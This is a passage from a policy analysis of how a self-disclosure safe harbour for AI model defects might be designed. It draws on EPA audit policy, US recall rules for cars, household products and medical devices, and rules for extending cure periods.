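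Suppose D's defect would do $60 million of harm to the public on average if left unrepaired, and repairing it costs $8 million. The repair then has a net benefit of $52 million. If D stays silent, there is a 20% chance that the defect is repaired. A report makes the repair certain, so the report is worth 80% of $52 million, or $41.6 million. If an examination costs $1 million, the saving on examinations is only $200,000 for each firm that reports. For a model in public use, nearly all the value of a report probably comes from the repair.

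This is an argument for charging reporters less than Kaplow and Shavell's formula would suggest, but doing so gives developers less reason to prevent defects. If the regulator waived D's penalty entirely, the total cost of the defect to D would fall by $13.6 million, from $21.6 million to $8 million. The regulator could instead raise the penalty for silence. At $200 million, silence would cost D $41.6 million, and D would report for any penalty up to $33.6 million. A legislature that wants developers both to report defects and to prevent them should therefore consider the full penalty as well as the discount for reporting.

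### Firms that would rather not look

These calculations all assume that D knows about the defect. Jennifer Arlen pointed out in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) that a company that polices itself also makes the government more likely to detect its employees' crimes. If the company is liable for any crimes that are detected, it may prefer to spend less on looking for them.

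Suppose D thinks there is a 30% chance that its model has a serious defect, and a thorough test would cost $1 million. If D does not test, its expected cost is 30% of $21.6 million, or about $6.5 million. Testing leaves records that an employee may leak or an investigator may demand, so suppose it raises the chance of detection from 20% to 40%. Once D has found the defect, the expected cost of staying silent is $43.2 million. D would then report if the regulator charged developers $20 million when they reported a defect.

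But D can work this out before it runs the test. Testing would cost $1 million, plus a 30% chance of paying $28 million for the penalty and the repair, or $9.4 million on average. That is more than the $6.5 million cost of not testing, so D doesn't test and the regulator never hears about the defect. D will test only if the penalty for reporters is below about $10.3 million. A discount can therefore be large enough to persuade a company to report a defect it knows about, but too small to persuade it to test for one.

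In *Environmental Self-Auditing* (2000), Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico concluded that a regulator could usually get both incentives right by basing the fine on how hard the firm had looked for violations. Regulators often can't observe that effort, so Pfaff and Sanchirico also considered observable signs of it, such as whether the firm disclosed or corrected the violation.

EPA's policy similarly gives a larger discount to a firm that found its violation through an audit or a compliance system than to one that found it by chance. EPA also promises not to request or use a firm's audit report to start an investigation, although it may seek the information if it has independent reason to suspect a violation. A similar promise would reduce the extra risk that testing creates for D.

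There is some evidence that firms think this way. EPA cited a 1995 Price Waterhouse survey in which more than half the corporate respondents said they would expand their environmental audits in exchange for reduced penalties, though they had an obvious interest in saying so. More than 90% of the companies that already ran audits said one reason was to find and correct violations before government inspectors found them. This suggests inspections were prompting firms to look for violations even before EPA offered to reduce penalties.

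### EPA's nine conditions

EPA issued the policy in 1995 and revised it in 2000. Mondaq's *How EPA's Audit Policy Can Benefit Compliance Focused Businesses*, a briefing of February 2026, treats the 2000 text as current, read together with guidance from 2021. A firm must meet nine conditions for the full benefit:

1. **Systematic discovery.** The firm found the violation through a periodic, documented and objective audit, or through a compliance system with written procedures, named people in charge and a way for staff to report problems without fear.
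2. **Voluntary discovery.** A reading from a pollution monitor that the law requires does not count.
3. **Prompt disclosure.** The firm has 21 days. EPA may agree to a longer period in advance when a firm plans to audit several facilities, and may accept a late report in exceptional cases.
4. **Independent discovery.** The firm got there before the government or an outsider. EPA can make an exception for a firm that did not know it was under civil investigation.
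5. **Correction and remediation.** The firm normally has 60 days to correct the violation and must certify in writing that it has done so. It must also remedy any harm that the violation caused.
6. **No recurrence.** The firm agrees to take preventive steps.
7. **No repeat violations.** The bar lasts three years at one facility, or five for a pattern across several.
8. **No excluded violations.** Violations that were seriously harmful or dangerous, or that broke an existing order, do not qualify.
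9. **Cooperation.** The firm gives EPA the information it needs and does not hide or destroy evidence.

The three years in the seventh condition run from the day the firm received notice of the earlier violation, whenever the violation took place. A violation for which the firm received a reduced penalty counts as an earlier violation too. So a firm that uses the policy once can't use it again at that facility for the same or a closely related problem until three years have passed.

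This would stop D from filing one report after another about the same weakness, but it would also hurt D if it repaired its model honestly, kept testing, and found a related flaw a year later. "Facility" also has no obvious counterpart in AI. If all D's models count as one facility, a single report could make D ineligible for three years across its whole business, but if each version of a model is a new facility, D can escape the bar by releasing an update.

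EPA's promise not to recommend criminal prosecution does not depend on the first condition, but the firm must act in good faith and adopt a systematic approach to preventing a recurrence. The promise does not cover individual managers, and it does not apply where EPA finds a management practice of concealing or condoning violations, or where senior people were consciously involved in the violation or willfully blind to it. A firm that discloses a possible crime must give EPA access to all its employees and every document EPA requests. An internal EPA board then reviews the case before the agency decides what to recommend.

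EPA publishes the terms of each compliance agreement, including the nature of the violation and the schedule for repair. This lets neighbours check that a factory does what it agreed to do. It also helps potential plaintiffs find violations to sue over, so a firm deciding whether to report has to account for the risk of lawsuits.

### Would D take EPA's bargain?

Suppose $30 million of D's $100 million penalty is what D gained by launching early. EPA's terms, as written, would leave D owing up to $30 million if an audit found the defect, and up to $47.5 million if an engineer found it by chance. Both are far above the $13.6 million D would accept. D would report only if it put the chance of detection above 35% in the first case, or above 51% in the second.

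EPA has been more generous in practice. *EPA Announces Renewed Emphasis on Self-Disclosure of Violations*, a briefing by the law firm Winston & Strawn, cites EPA's figure that it tried to recover the economic gain in less than 1% of more than 10,500 disclosures. If D could count on that, it would owe nothing for a defect that its audit found, and would report it. It would still owe $17.5 million for a defect found by chance, because that fails the audit condition, and would stay silent.

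D probably could not count on having its gain forgiven, though. EPA's policy lets the agency forgive a gain when the amount is insignificant, and most firms gain very little by failing to file a form. A regulator would find it harder to forgive a gain of $30 million.

### What firms disclose

EPA reported that by October 1999 about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities, and that the number of disclosures had risen every year. In an EPA survey of firms that had used the policy, 88% of respondents said they would use it again. The survey doesn't show how many other firms looked at the terms and decided not to disclose.

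The agency now requires firms to make most civil disclosures through a website called eDisclosure, which processes the more routine ones automatically. Winston & Strawn put the number of disclosures at about 545 a year. Over half involve the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which requires companies to report the hazardous chemicals they store or release. A typical violation is a failure to file one of the required forms. Fire crews may need these forms to know what is inside a burning building, but a company can usually fix the violation by filing the missing form.

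In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Pfaff and Sanchirico compared disclosed violations with those that EPA found through ordinary enforcement, and concluded that the typical disclosed violation was relatively minor and more likely to concern reporting. D's calculation may explain why. A late form costs little to correct and seldom leads to a lawsuit, so even a small chance of detection makes disclosure worthwhile. A leaking tank or a badly designed process is expensive to repair, and neighbours may sue the owner. EPA's exclusion for serious harm also makes disclosed violations more likely to be minor.

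Minor confessions can still be useful, but a regulator should examine some of the firms that make them, because a firm might admit to a small violation to hide a large one. Kaplow and Shavell extended their model to cover violations of different seriousness. Suppose the maximum penalty is $100 million, a firm that confesses to a serious violation pays $20 million, and one that confesses to a minor violation pays $5 million. Under their formula, the regulator should examine 20% of the firms that report nothing, about 16% of those that report a minor violation, and none of those that report a serious one. If it examined fewer of the firms that report a minor violation, a firm with a serious violation would do better by confessing only to a minor one.

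In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found that regulators treated voluntary disclosure as a sign that a firm was policing itself well, and moved their enforcement effort elsewhere. Sarah Stafford found a similar pattern in hazardous waste data in *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (2007). Facilities that disclosed violations were less likely to be inspected afterwards, and the benefit was larger for those with poor records. She suggested that some facilities might be disclosing strategically to reduce future enforcement. For those facilities, less enforcement may be worth more than the reduced fine.

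The research also supports the model's main prediction, that firms disclose violations when they expect the government to find out anyway. Stafford found that frequently inspected facilities were more likely to disclose. Short and Toffel, in *Coerced Confessions* (2008), found the same of facilities that had recently been through an enforcement action. Regulators don't choose their targets at random, so part of this may be because facilities with more violations attract more inspectors and also have more to disclose. Even so, neither study gives much support for replacing inspections with self-disclosure.

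EPA may now be testing the reverse approach, encouraging voluntary correction while easing enforcement. In December 2025 its enforcement office adopted a "compliance first" policy. Mondaq's *EPA Enforcement In 2026 Expected To Be Heavily Influenced By Pritzlaff Memo* reports that the policy promotes voluntary "find and fix" programmes but also suspends the use of third-party audits and advanced monitoring in settlements. Mondaq's *EPA Puts Compliance First*, from June 2026, reports that enforcement remains available but is no longer the default response to a violation.

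The two halves of this policy may conflict, because leniency for firms that confess works only if the regulator is noticeably less lenient with those it catches. If D expected to pay only $20 million after being caught, the expected cost of staying silent would be 0.2 × $28 million, or $5.6 million. That is less than the cost of the repair, so D would stay silent even if the regulator offered to waive all penalties for confessing.

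### Do firms that report become safer?

Toffel and Short found that firms that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. They concluded that the lighter enforcement these firms received seemed justified.

This is encouraging, but it has two possible explanations. The policy may have changed the firms by getting them to set up the audits and procedures that EPA asks for. Or the firms that disclosed may have already been determined to improve, perhaps because a new manager wanted to clear up old problems and prevent new ones. Researchers can compare these firms with similar ones that did not disclose, but they can't easily observe which firms had already decided to improve.

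Toffel and Short's results can help an inspector decide where to go next, because the inspector only needs to know that disclosers tend to behave better, whatever the reason. They are much weaker evidence that offering a safe harbour makes anyone safer, which is what a legislature needs to know when deciding whether to create one.

An earlier version of the study gives a further reason for caution. In their 2008 working paper, Toffel and Short found that abnormal events leading to toxic pollution declined on average at facilities that committed to police themselves. They found strong evidence of a decline among facilities with clean records, but none among those with more problematic histories. If the commitment itself caused the decline, one might expect it to help most at the facilities with the most to fix. The result fits better with the idea that good firms use the policy to show that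 they are good, although it's also possible that bad firms need more help than a promise and a discount can give them.

Short and Toffel later studied when such promises lead to real changes, using data on hundreds of industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act. Facilities were more likely to keep their promises when regulators inspected them heavily, and less likely when they had promised under an explicit threat of sanctions. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else* summarises the result as "watching them is more effective than warning them". This suggests that the regulator running a disclose-and-fix safe harbour should keep checking on the repair after accepting the report.

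### A handful of AI developers

Some of this applies directly to AI. D's lawyers can do the same calculation as a chemical company's lawyers, and will probably reach the same conclusion about a defect that nobody else is likely to find. The chance of detection is therefore the first thing for a legislature to work on. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes an industry with "systemic opacity in key areas" and recommends whistleblower protections and outside evaluation to make it more transparent. Both would also raise the expected cost of staying silent. If they raised D's chance of detection from 10% to 40%, the most that D would pay to come forward would rise from $2.8 million to $35.2 million.

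An AI safe harbour has to be justified by getting problems fixed sooner, because the savings on inspections hardly matter. With five developers and a 20% examination rate, each confession would save a fifth of one examination on average. A regulator with so few companies to watch could examine all of them every year, as the FRONTIER Act would have its verifiers do for the largest developers.

The problem of minor confessions could also be worse with AI. The equivalent of a missing chemical form might be a late summary or an out-of-date passage in a published framework. A developer might report a few of these each year, build a reputation for candour, and say nothing about the test result that worries its engineers. The regulator most wants reports of serious defects, so it could give those the largest discounts. EPA does nearly the opposite when it excludes violations that may have presented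 an imminent danger. This is understandable, since few governments want to be seen forgiving a company that put lives at risk. But the same exclusion for AI would deny a discount to developers with dangerous models, whose silence would do the most harm.

EPA's practice of agreeing on audits in advance seems easier to borrow. A developer could agree with the regulator on which models to test, what to test them for, and by when, and in return get more time to report what it finds. This would help discourage developers from deliberately staying ignorant, because they would be promised lenient treatment before they knew the results. The regulator would also know which tests the developer had agreed to run, and could ask about any for which it received no report.

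D would want that promise to be firmer than EPA's. Mondaq's *Environmental Self-Audits*, a May 2026 briefing, notes that EPA's protection can shift with each administration's priorities, and that state programmes have historically been more predictable. A chemical company can tolerate some uncertainty because it can look up how EPA handled thousands of earlier disclosures, but the first AI developer to report would have no such record. If only a few reports followed each year, it could take a decade or more to collect enough cases to repeat Toffel and Short's study for AI.

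## When the clock starts and what must be done while it runs: product recall rules

If D decides to report, it still has to know when the clock starts and what it must do about a model that people are using while its engineers look for the cause. US rules for cars, household products and medical devices each deal with these two problems differently.

### Four places to start the clock

In a longer version of D's example, a customer complained about a strange answer on day −20, and nobody followed it up. On day 0, an employee found that the model breaks a safety requirement. Engineers confirmed the defect and its cause on day 40, and D filed its report on day 45. A 60-day cure period would end on day 40, 60, 100 or 105, depending on which of these events starts it.

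Starting the clock at the first signal gives the regulator the earliest warning but the weakest reports. Suppose D receives 500 complaints a month and five of them point to a real nonconformity. If every complaint starts a clock, D must either investigate all 500 immediately or send the regulator 100 reports for each real problem. Sending the reports takes less work, but the regulator would struggle to find the serious ones among the rest. D might also make its complaint form harder to find so that it receives fewer complaints.

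EPA's policy and the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour duty to report incidents both start the clock at reasonable belief. On day 0, D can tell the regulator which requirement the model breaks and how the employee noticed, though not the cause. But D and the regulator may later disagree about what a reasonable person would have believed, which gives D a reason to describe worrying test results vaguely.

If the clock starts only when D confirms the defect, the report will be much better, because D can name the cause and propose a repair. But D controls how quickly it confirms the defect. It could assign two engineers instead of twenty, or postpone the meeting that makes the finding official, while its customers keep using the model.

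D has even more control over a clock that starts when it files. Such a clock can work for the cure period only if the law sets a separate deadline for filing. Otherwise D could spend as long as it liked on the repair and report the defect a day before finishing.

### Cars: five working days from a decision

Under US vehicle law, the clock starts when a defect is confirmed. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* requires a manufacturer to report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days after a defect "has been determined to be safety related". Either the manufacturer or the agency can make that determination. The first report needs only the basic facts, such as which vehicles have the defect and what it is, and the manufacturer can send the rest later.

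Some manufacturers thought from the start that the five-day deadline was too short. The truck maker International Harvester asked for 15 days, citing the information the report had to contain, according to a letter from Carter (1971) in *FMVSR Interpretation*. The deadline is still five days. A short deadline is easier to defend when the first report can be incomplete.

The harder problem is deciding when the manufacturer made its determination. In 2014 General Motors recalled some of its cars because the ignition switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. A GM committee ordered the recall on 31 January, and the company told NHTSA on 7 February, exactly five working days later. Counted from the committee's decision, GM was on time. But GM's engineers had known about problems with the switch for years, and NHTSA's view is that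 a manufacturer can't escape the duty to report by declining to reach a conclusion. In May 2014 GM admitted that it had reported late and agreed to pay $35 million, then the legal maximum.

NHTSA also collects earlier signals. A 2002 rule requires manufacturers to send it information that "could indicate the existence of potential safety-related defects", and the agency looks for patterns in the data. This avoids some of the trouble with a first-signal trigger, because the manufacturer does not have to decide whether each complaint reveals a defect, and reporting does not start a cure period. An AI regulator could similarly ask D for regular counts of complaints and failed tests, which would make it harder for D to claim later that it had noticed nothing.

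A manufacturer must write to owners within 60 days of reporting a defect. If it has no remedy by then, it must write again when it has one. The Code of Federal Regulations also prohibits the sale of new vehicles that have the defect. The manufacturer then files quarterly reports so that NHTSA can track repairs and see how many owners have responded. The reporting rules set no single deadline for repairing every car, and many owners keep driving while they wait for parts.

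### Household products: 24 hours, and up to ten days to investigate

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) starts its clock earlier. Makers, importers, distributors and retailers must report "immediately" once they have information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard. Section 1115.14 of the Code of Federal Regulations defines "immediately" as within 24 hours.

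If the information is not clearly reportable, the firm may investigate first. The investigation should normally take no more than ten working days, unless the firm can show that a longer period is reasonable. After those ten days, the Commission treats the firm as knowing whatever a reasonable, prompt and diligent investigation would have found. For D, this is probably the most useful clause in any of the recall rules. D could take time to check the employee's finding, but after two weeks it could no longer use its failure to investigate as an excuse.

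The clause does not guarantee a quick recall. Public Interest Network's *Safe at Home* (2024) describes a woman whose PowerXL juicer broke apart in May 2021 and threw a piece of metal into her stomach. The company recalled 469,000 of the juicers in June 2023. By then 261 people had complained, 47 of them about injuries.

Some delays arise at the agency. In an ordinary case, CPSC staff first make a preliminary determination that the product has a defect that creates a substantial hazard, then negotiate a corrective action plan with the firm. *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2020), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, examined 131 cases from 2016 to 2019. The preliminary determination took more than three months in 78 of them and more than a year in six. If a firm refuses to cooperate, the agency can seek a mandatory recall, but most of those cases took over a year and one took almost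 seven. The product stays on sale throughout unless the agency takes separate legal action to stop it.

### Fast Track

CPSC created its Fast Track programme in 1995 to avoid this delay. A firm that joins must stop selling the product immediately and be ready to start a recall within 20 working days. In return, CPSC makes no preliminary determination about the product. CPSC's *Fast Track Questions* lists what the recall plan must contain, including a joint news release and either a full refund or a fully tested repair or replacement.

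The firm gains speed and avoids an official finding that customers could use against it in court. Avoiding the finding could matter a great deal to D, since a firm can fear lawsuits more than it values any discount on its penalty. If a government finding would add $5 million to the damages D expects to pay, avoiding it is worth $5 million to D and costs the government nothing. Injured customers may bear the cost, because they would have to prove the defect without the agency's help.

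The best evidence on the programme's speed is the CPSC Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Fast Track Recall Program* (2017). During the pilot, firms took an average of 14 working days to begin corrective action. The audit found that 96.9% of the cases opened in the 2016 fiscal year met the 20-day goal. Staff finish a safety assessment within seven working days for a Fast Track case, compared with up to 40 for an ordinary one. About a third of recall cases used Fast Track, both during the pilot and in 2016.

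That last figure measures the time until the firm stopped selling the product, and doesn't show how soon customers got a refund or a repair. About 80% of firms had stopped selling before CPSC opened a case, and CPSC scored those cases as taking zero days, so most sales ended before Fast Track could have had any effect. Firms also choose whether to join, and those with a simple defect and an obvious remedy are the most likely to do so, which probably explains some of the gap between Fast Track and ordinary cases. Still, the auditors concluded that the programme was effective, and the firms they surveyed overwhelmingly agreed.

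Fast Track does not excuse late reporting. LexBlog's *Second Up to Bat at ICPHSO and Swinging Hard* (2026) reports that CPSC now intends to review every recall for a failure to report in time, including Fast Track recalls, which it used to investigate more lightly. CPSC's *FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025) sets a target of deciding whether to open a civil penalty investigation within 90 days of the recall announcement in 95% of cases. Civil penalties have been rare (GAO counted 59 from 2010 to 2019), and criminal cases rarer still. But a firm that discovers an old defect could now join Fast Track, meet all its requirements, and three months later receive a letter about its late report. This may deter firms that have kept quiet for too long from coming forward.

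D might not be accepted into Fast Track anyway. CPSC does not use it for products that may violate the agency's mandatory standards, and D's model breaks a binding requirement. The agency also favours firms that can clearly identify the defect, which D can't do on day 0.

### Medical devices: 30 days to warn, 60 to fix

FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016) is closer to what D needs, because it concerns software flaws that nobody may have exploited yet. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires device makers to report certain repairs that they make to reduce a risk to health. Under the guidance, the agency does not intend to enforce that duty for a security flaw if the manufacturer meets four conditions:

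- The manufacturer knows of no deaths or serious injuries linked to the flaw.
- Within 30 days of learning of the flaw, it tells customers, identifies interim controls and draws up a plan for the repair.
- Within 60 days of learning of it, it fixes the flaw, checks that the fix works and distributes it.
- It actively participates in an information-sharing organisation, where device makers exchange warnings about such flaws, and gives that organisation its notices to customers.

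The notice to customers has to describe the flaw and its likely effects as far as the manufacturer understands them, and explain that a fix is on the way. The manufacturer can therefore warn customers before it knows the cause. Both deadlines run from "learning of the vulnerability". In one of FDA's examples, someone tells a manufacturer that a device has open communication ports, and the manufacturer's analysis shows that an attacker could use them to install unauthorised software. The 30 days start when the manufacturer learns of the ports, so the time it spends on analysis counts towards the 30 days.

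In another example, a manufacturer finds a flaw in a device and has no software update ready. Within 30 days it tells hospitals to disconnect the device from their networks, which reduces the risk to an acceptable level. It decides that hospitals can't work this way permanently, and distributes a patch within 60 days. The guidance allows an interim control to become the permanent solution if it reduces the risk enough, but a control should not create more risk than the flaw did.

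Unusually, a manufacturer that meets the conditions does not have to report to the regulator. It instead discloses the flaw to customers and other manufacturers, who can act on it directly. In FDA's example, an implantable heart device has a built-in password that outsiders could exploit. The manufacturer patches the flaw within 60 days but still has to report to FDA because it does not belong to an information-sharing organisation. A manufacturer also has to report a flaw that may have caused a patient's death.

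This protection is limited. The guidance binds neither FDA nor manufacturers, and it waives one reporting duty without excusing the flaw. If a manufacturer leaves a serious flaw unrepaired, FDA may still treat the device as violating the law. The guidance still seems to be in effect after FDA's recent changes. The agency added a cover note about new quality rules that took effect in February 2026, and Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) describes FDA's latest guidance, on devices not yet on the market, as a supplement to the postmarket guidance.

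### D under the three sets of rules

The table shows how each set of rules applies to D, assuming that day 0 is a Monday, that no holidays fall in the following weeks, and that the employee's discovery counts as a determination under the vehicle rule.

| Rules | Notice | Interim measures | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicles | Regulator by day 7, users within 60 days after that | No new sales of the defective product | No single date |
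| Household products, with Fast Track | Regulator by day 1, or about day 15 if D needs to investigate | Sales stop immediately | Recall ready to start 20 working days after the report, so day 29 if D reports on day 1 |
| Medical devices | Users by day 30 | Controls identified by day 30 | Day 60 |

D has an output filter ready on day 10 and a retrained model on day 150. Under the device rules, the filter would be enough if it reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Otherwise, D would need the retrained model and would miss the deadline by 90 days. Under Fast Track, D could offer the filter as its remedy by day 29 if it had fully tested the filter by then.

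Fast Track also lets a firm offer a remedy without diagnosing the defect. A firm that can't explain why its toaster catches fire can take the toaster back and refund the price. D could likewise withdraw the model and refund its customers on day 1. That would protect the public, but it would probably cost D far more than a toaster recall costs a firm with a hundred other products.

### Separate clocks for notice, interim measures and repair

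EPA counts both the disclosure deadline and the repair deadline from discovery, which works for a simple violation such as a missing form. But if D takes 40 of the 60 days to find the cause of its defect, it has only 20 left to design, test and release a repair. D might rush out a bad repair or, worse, avoid writing down anything that looks like a discovery until its engineers have nearly finished the repair.

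It would be better to tie each duty to what D can know at the time. On day 0 D knows which model has failed and which requirement it broke, so it can send a short report within a few days, as a car manufacturer does. It also knows enough to limit the danger. When medical device makers have no data on how likely a flaw is to cause harm, they conventionally assume a reasonable worst case. The FDA accepts this but suggests using a scoring system for security flaws instead. If D assumed a reasonable worst case, it would start with a broad restriction and narrow it as its engineers ruled out causes.

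D can't honestly promise a repair date until it understands the defect. NHTSA (2005) faced a similar choice over how soon manufacturers should notify their dealers. It first proposed a deadline of five days after the manufacturer told the agency. In 1999 it instead proposed a reasonable time, following a schedule that the manufacturer would file with its defect report. An AI regulator could require D to submit a plan by day 30 that proposes a repair date, and then hold D to that repair date.

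D may investigate slowly and propose a distant date. Interim measures discourage this, because D loses money for as long as they last. But if they cost too much, D won't report at all. In the earlier example, D has a 20% chance of being caught. Even if the regulator waived the whole penalty, D would stay silent if reporting brought more than $17 million of extra costs that it would otherwise face only if caught. If the restriction lasts the 150 days until D finishes retraining, D can bear about $113,000 a day. If the regulator lifts it when the filter is ready on day 10, D can bear $1.7 million a day. A company that takes in $4.6 million a day would pass the $17 million limit within four days of a complete shutdown.

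A rule requiring D to suspend its model after every report would therefore get few reports from large developers. The regulator could instead ask for the narrowest restriction that reduces the risk to an acceptable level, such as switching off one function or limiting access to customers D has vetted. Someone other than D should probably confirm that the restriction works, since D has an interest in concluding that it does. For the most dangerous defects, a complete suspension may be the only adequate measure. The regulator would then need a high chance of detecting unreported defects, because leniency alone would not persuade D to report them.

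### How far the recall analogy goes

If D runs the model on its own servers, then unlike a juicer company it can restrict its product for every user within minutes, without asking anyone to return anything. By comparison, CPSC's target response rate for consumer product recalls is 43%, though GAO notes that response rates understate how many dangerous products have gone out of use, because people may simply throw away a cheap product. A regulator could therefore give D hours to restrict a hosted model, where it would give a manufacturer weeks to start a recall.

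Acting quickly can also do harm. If a hospital uses D's model to sort urgent cases, a sudden shutdown could hurt patients whom the defect would never have affected. FDA's warning about controls that create more risk than the flaw applies here, so D may need to give some customers notice or a substitute.

The recall analogy works badly for released weights. Once D has published them, anyone can copy the model and run it on their own machines. D can take down its download page on day 0, but existing copies will remain in use. Car manufacturers keep lists of owners and can write to them, while D may not know who has its model. Recalls also depend on owners wanting the repair. Most people would return a juicer that might explode, but someone who uses a model to write malicious software has a reason to keep the faulty version, and may learn from D's warning which version to look for.

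If a safe harbour required D to remove the defect from every copy, no developer of open-weight models could qualify, so they would have little reason to report. The law could instead require D to withdraw the download, warn users and publish a corrected version. The objection is that a developer would then get the same protection for a much less effective repair, after choosing to release its model in a form it could not take back. A legislature that accepts this objection could require more testing before developers release weights, or offer open-weight developers a smaller reduction in penalties.

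Behavioural failures, in hosted and released models alike, make the date of knowledge even harder to establish than it was for GM. A car with a badly designed switch has that switch every time someone drives it, whereas D's model might fail once in 10,000 answers. At 10 million answers a day, that is 1,000 failures a day, yet a tester who tries 1,000 prompts has only about a one in ten chance of seeing any. An employee who sees one failure and can't reproduce it may reasonably think it was a mistake in the test.

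It is also hard to show that the repair has worked. If the retrained model gives 1,000 good answers in a row, the old model could easily have done the same. D would need about 30,000 tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is now below one in 10,000, and about 3 million to be as confident that it is below one in a million. These figures hold only if the test prompts resemble what real users ask, which D can't be sure of, especially if some users are trying to provoke the failure.

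If a rule requires D to have "removed" the defect, it may therefore be unclear whether D has complied. FDA's test of whether the remaining risk is acceptable suits a model better, as long as the regulator and D agree in advance on the maximum failure rate and the number and kind of tests. A single new failure on day 200 would then not prove that D had failed to make the repair. D would compare the failure rate with the agreed limit and check whether retraining had introduced another fault, as FDA expects manufacturers to do when they change a device's software.

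## How a cure period is extended

In D's example so far, the retraining has taken 150 days. In a harder version, D must first rebuild part of its training data, so the repair takes 300 days, but the legal cure period is only 60. Before D reports anything, its lawyers will want to know how it can get the other 240 days.

### What the clause has to settle

A legislature has to decide whether extensions are automatic or on request, who rules on a request, and what the developer must show. It also has to set the length of each extension and the number of times a developer can ask. It needs a rule for when a cure period expires before a request is decided.

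The rules for extensions on EPA's eDisclosure website depend on the type of violation. EPA (2015) allows no extension for the routine violations that the website processes automatically. A firm that misses the 60-day deadline is moved to a second category, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Firms in that category learn whether they qualify for a reduced penalty only if EPA considers taking action against them.

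Firms whose violations start in the second category can add 30 days online without giving a reason. They can then ask for more time, up to 180 days after discovery, but must justify it. According to National Law Review, a legal news site, EPA neither grants nor denies these longer requests when firms make them. A firm continues its repair and may not learn until much later whether EPA thought the delay reasonable. The law firm Paul, Weiss adds that a long extension could be a factor in EPA's enforcement decision.

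The free 30 days are sensible because they prevent arguments about small delays. The longer extension would be little use to D, because it would end 120 days before D finished and D would spend much of that time unsure whether it was still protected.

### Pausing, lengthening and renewing

A regulator can extend D's cure period by pausing the clock, adding days or granting a further full term. On day 20 of its 60-day cure period, D thinks it needs another 100 days to find the cause of the defect. If the regulator pauses the clock until D finds the cause, and D finds it on day 120 as expected, the remaining 40 days run out on day 160. If the regulator instead adds 100 days to the period, the deadline is also day 160.

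The two methods differ when D's estimate is wrong. If D finds the cause on day 50, the pause ends and the deadline becomes day 90, while the lengthened deadline is still day 160. If D needs until day 220, the pause moves the deadline to day 260, but the lengthened period expires before D knows what to repair. An unlimited pause therefore puts the risk of a slow investigation on the public, while a lengthened period puts it on D.

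If the regulator renews the cure period for a further full term, D gets another 60 days when the first 60 run out. Its deadline moves to day 120, then to day 180 if the regulator renews again. The regulator can look at D's work before deciding on each renewal.

Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older and disabled people, has used this kind of renewal against companies. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), its contractors could withhold payments for up to 180 days from a healthcare provider under investigation. To extend this, a contractor had to ask in writing, and the Medicare agency had to notify the provider before deciding whether to allow up to 180 more days. An AI regulator could likewise tell D's customers when D asks for a renewal.

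### Four working models

Four US rules show how regulators combine these methods. Three are in the Code of Federal Regulations. The health-privacy rule gives a firm time to correct a violation. *Notification of failure to comply or existence of a defect* gives companies that build or supply nuclear plants time to evaluate a possible defect. *Requirements for reporting and returning of overpayments* gives healthcare providers time to return money that Medicare paid them by mistake. Under the fourth rule, a company that confesses to a cartel gets time to complete its leniency application, as the US government explained in a submission to the OECD's *Use of Markers in Leniency Programs* (2014).

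| Rule | First period | Ground for more time | Who decides | Outer limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Health privacy | 30 days to correct | Nature and extent of the failure | Secretary of Health and Human Services | None stated |
| Nuclear supply | 60 days to evaluate | Evaluation not finished | The firm, by filing an interim report | None stated |
| Medicare overpayments | 60 days to report and repay | Timely, good-faith search for related overpayments | Nobody in advance | The pause ends by day 180 |
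| Cartel leniency | Usually 30 days to complete an application | Cooperation and progress | Justice Department's Antitrust Division | Usually a few months |

The health-privacy rule is the most flexible and the hardest to plan around. D could argue that a defect requiring 300 days of retraining is the kind of failure that deserves a longer period. But the rule contains no procedure for requesting time in advance, so a firm might have to finish late and then argue that the delay was appropriate. Even if the firm lost that argument and the cure period had run out, the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) let the Secretary waive all or part of an excessive penalty.

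A nuclear supplier, by contrast, can give itself more time. If it can't finish evaluating a problem within 60 days of discovering it, it must send the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a written interim report that describes the problem and states when the evaluation will be complete. The rule doesn't require the NRC to approve the new date, but the commission publishes such reports. NRC's *Part 21 Reports* lists one from January 2026 about a type of relay at the FitzPatrick nuclear plant.

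This model covers only the evaluation. If D finished its evaluation on day 100, it would have five working days to inform a director or responsible officer, who would then have two days to notify the commission and 30 days to send a full written report. The report must state how long the corrective action will take, but the notification rule sets no maximum. A supplier that lacks the skill to evaluate the problem gets no extra time. It must tell its customers within five working days of realising this, so that they can evaluate the problem themselves.

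The Medicare agency added its pause in 2024 to clarify how much time providers had to investigate, according to Holland & Knight's *Final Medicare Overpayment Rules a Mixed Bag for Providers* (2024). A provider that finds one overpayment often suspects others with the same cause. The pause lets the provider look for them before the deadline for the first one passes.

The rule does not specify how many days are left when the pause ends. The law firm McBrayer reads it as a true pause, after which the unused part of the 60 days runs. On that reading, if the investigation starts at once and takes the full 180 days, the provider would have until day 240. National Law Review read the agency's proposal as making day 180 the final deadline. The word "suspended" fits McBrayer's reading better, but a legislature copying the rule for AI could avoid the dispute by including a worked example with dates.

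A pause can also fail retroactively. McBrayer warns that if a provider doesn't investigate promptly and in good faith, the 60-day clock never stopped. The provider may learn this months after its deadline passed, when the government can already treat the money as an obligation under the federal false-claims statute. The law firm Reed Smith therefore advises providers to document the dates on which they discovered the first overpayment and began to investigate. D would be safer with a written extension from the regulator.

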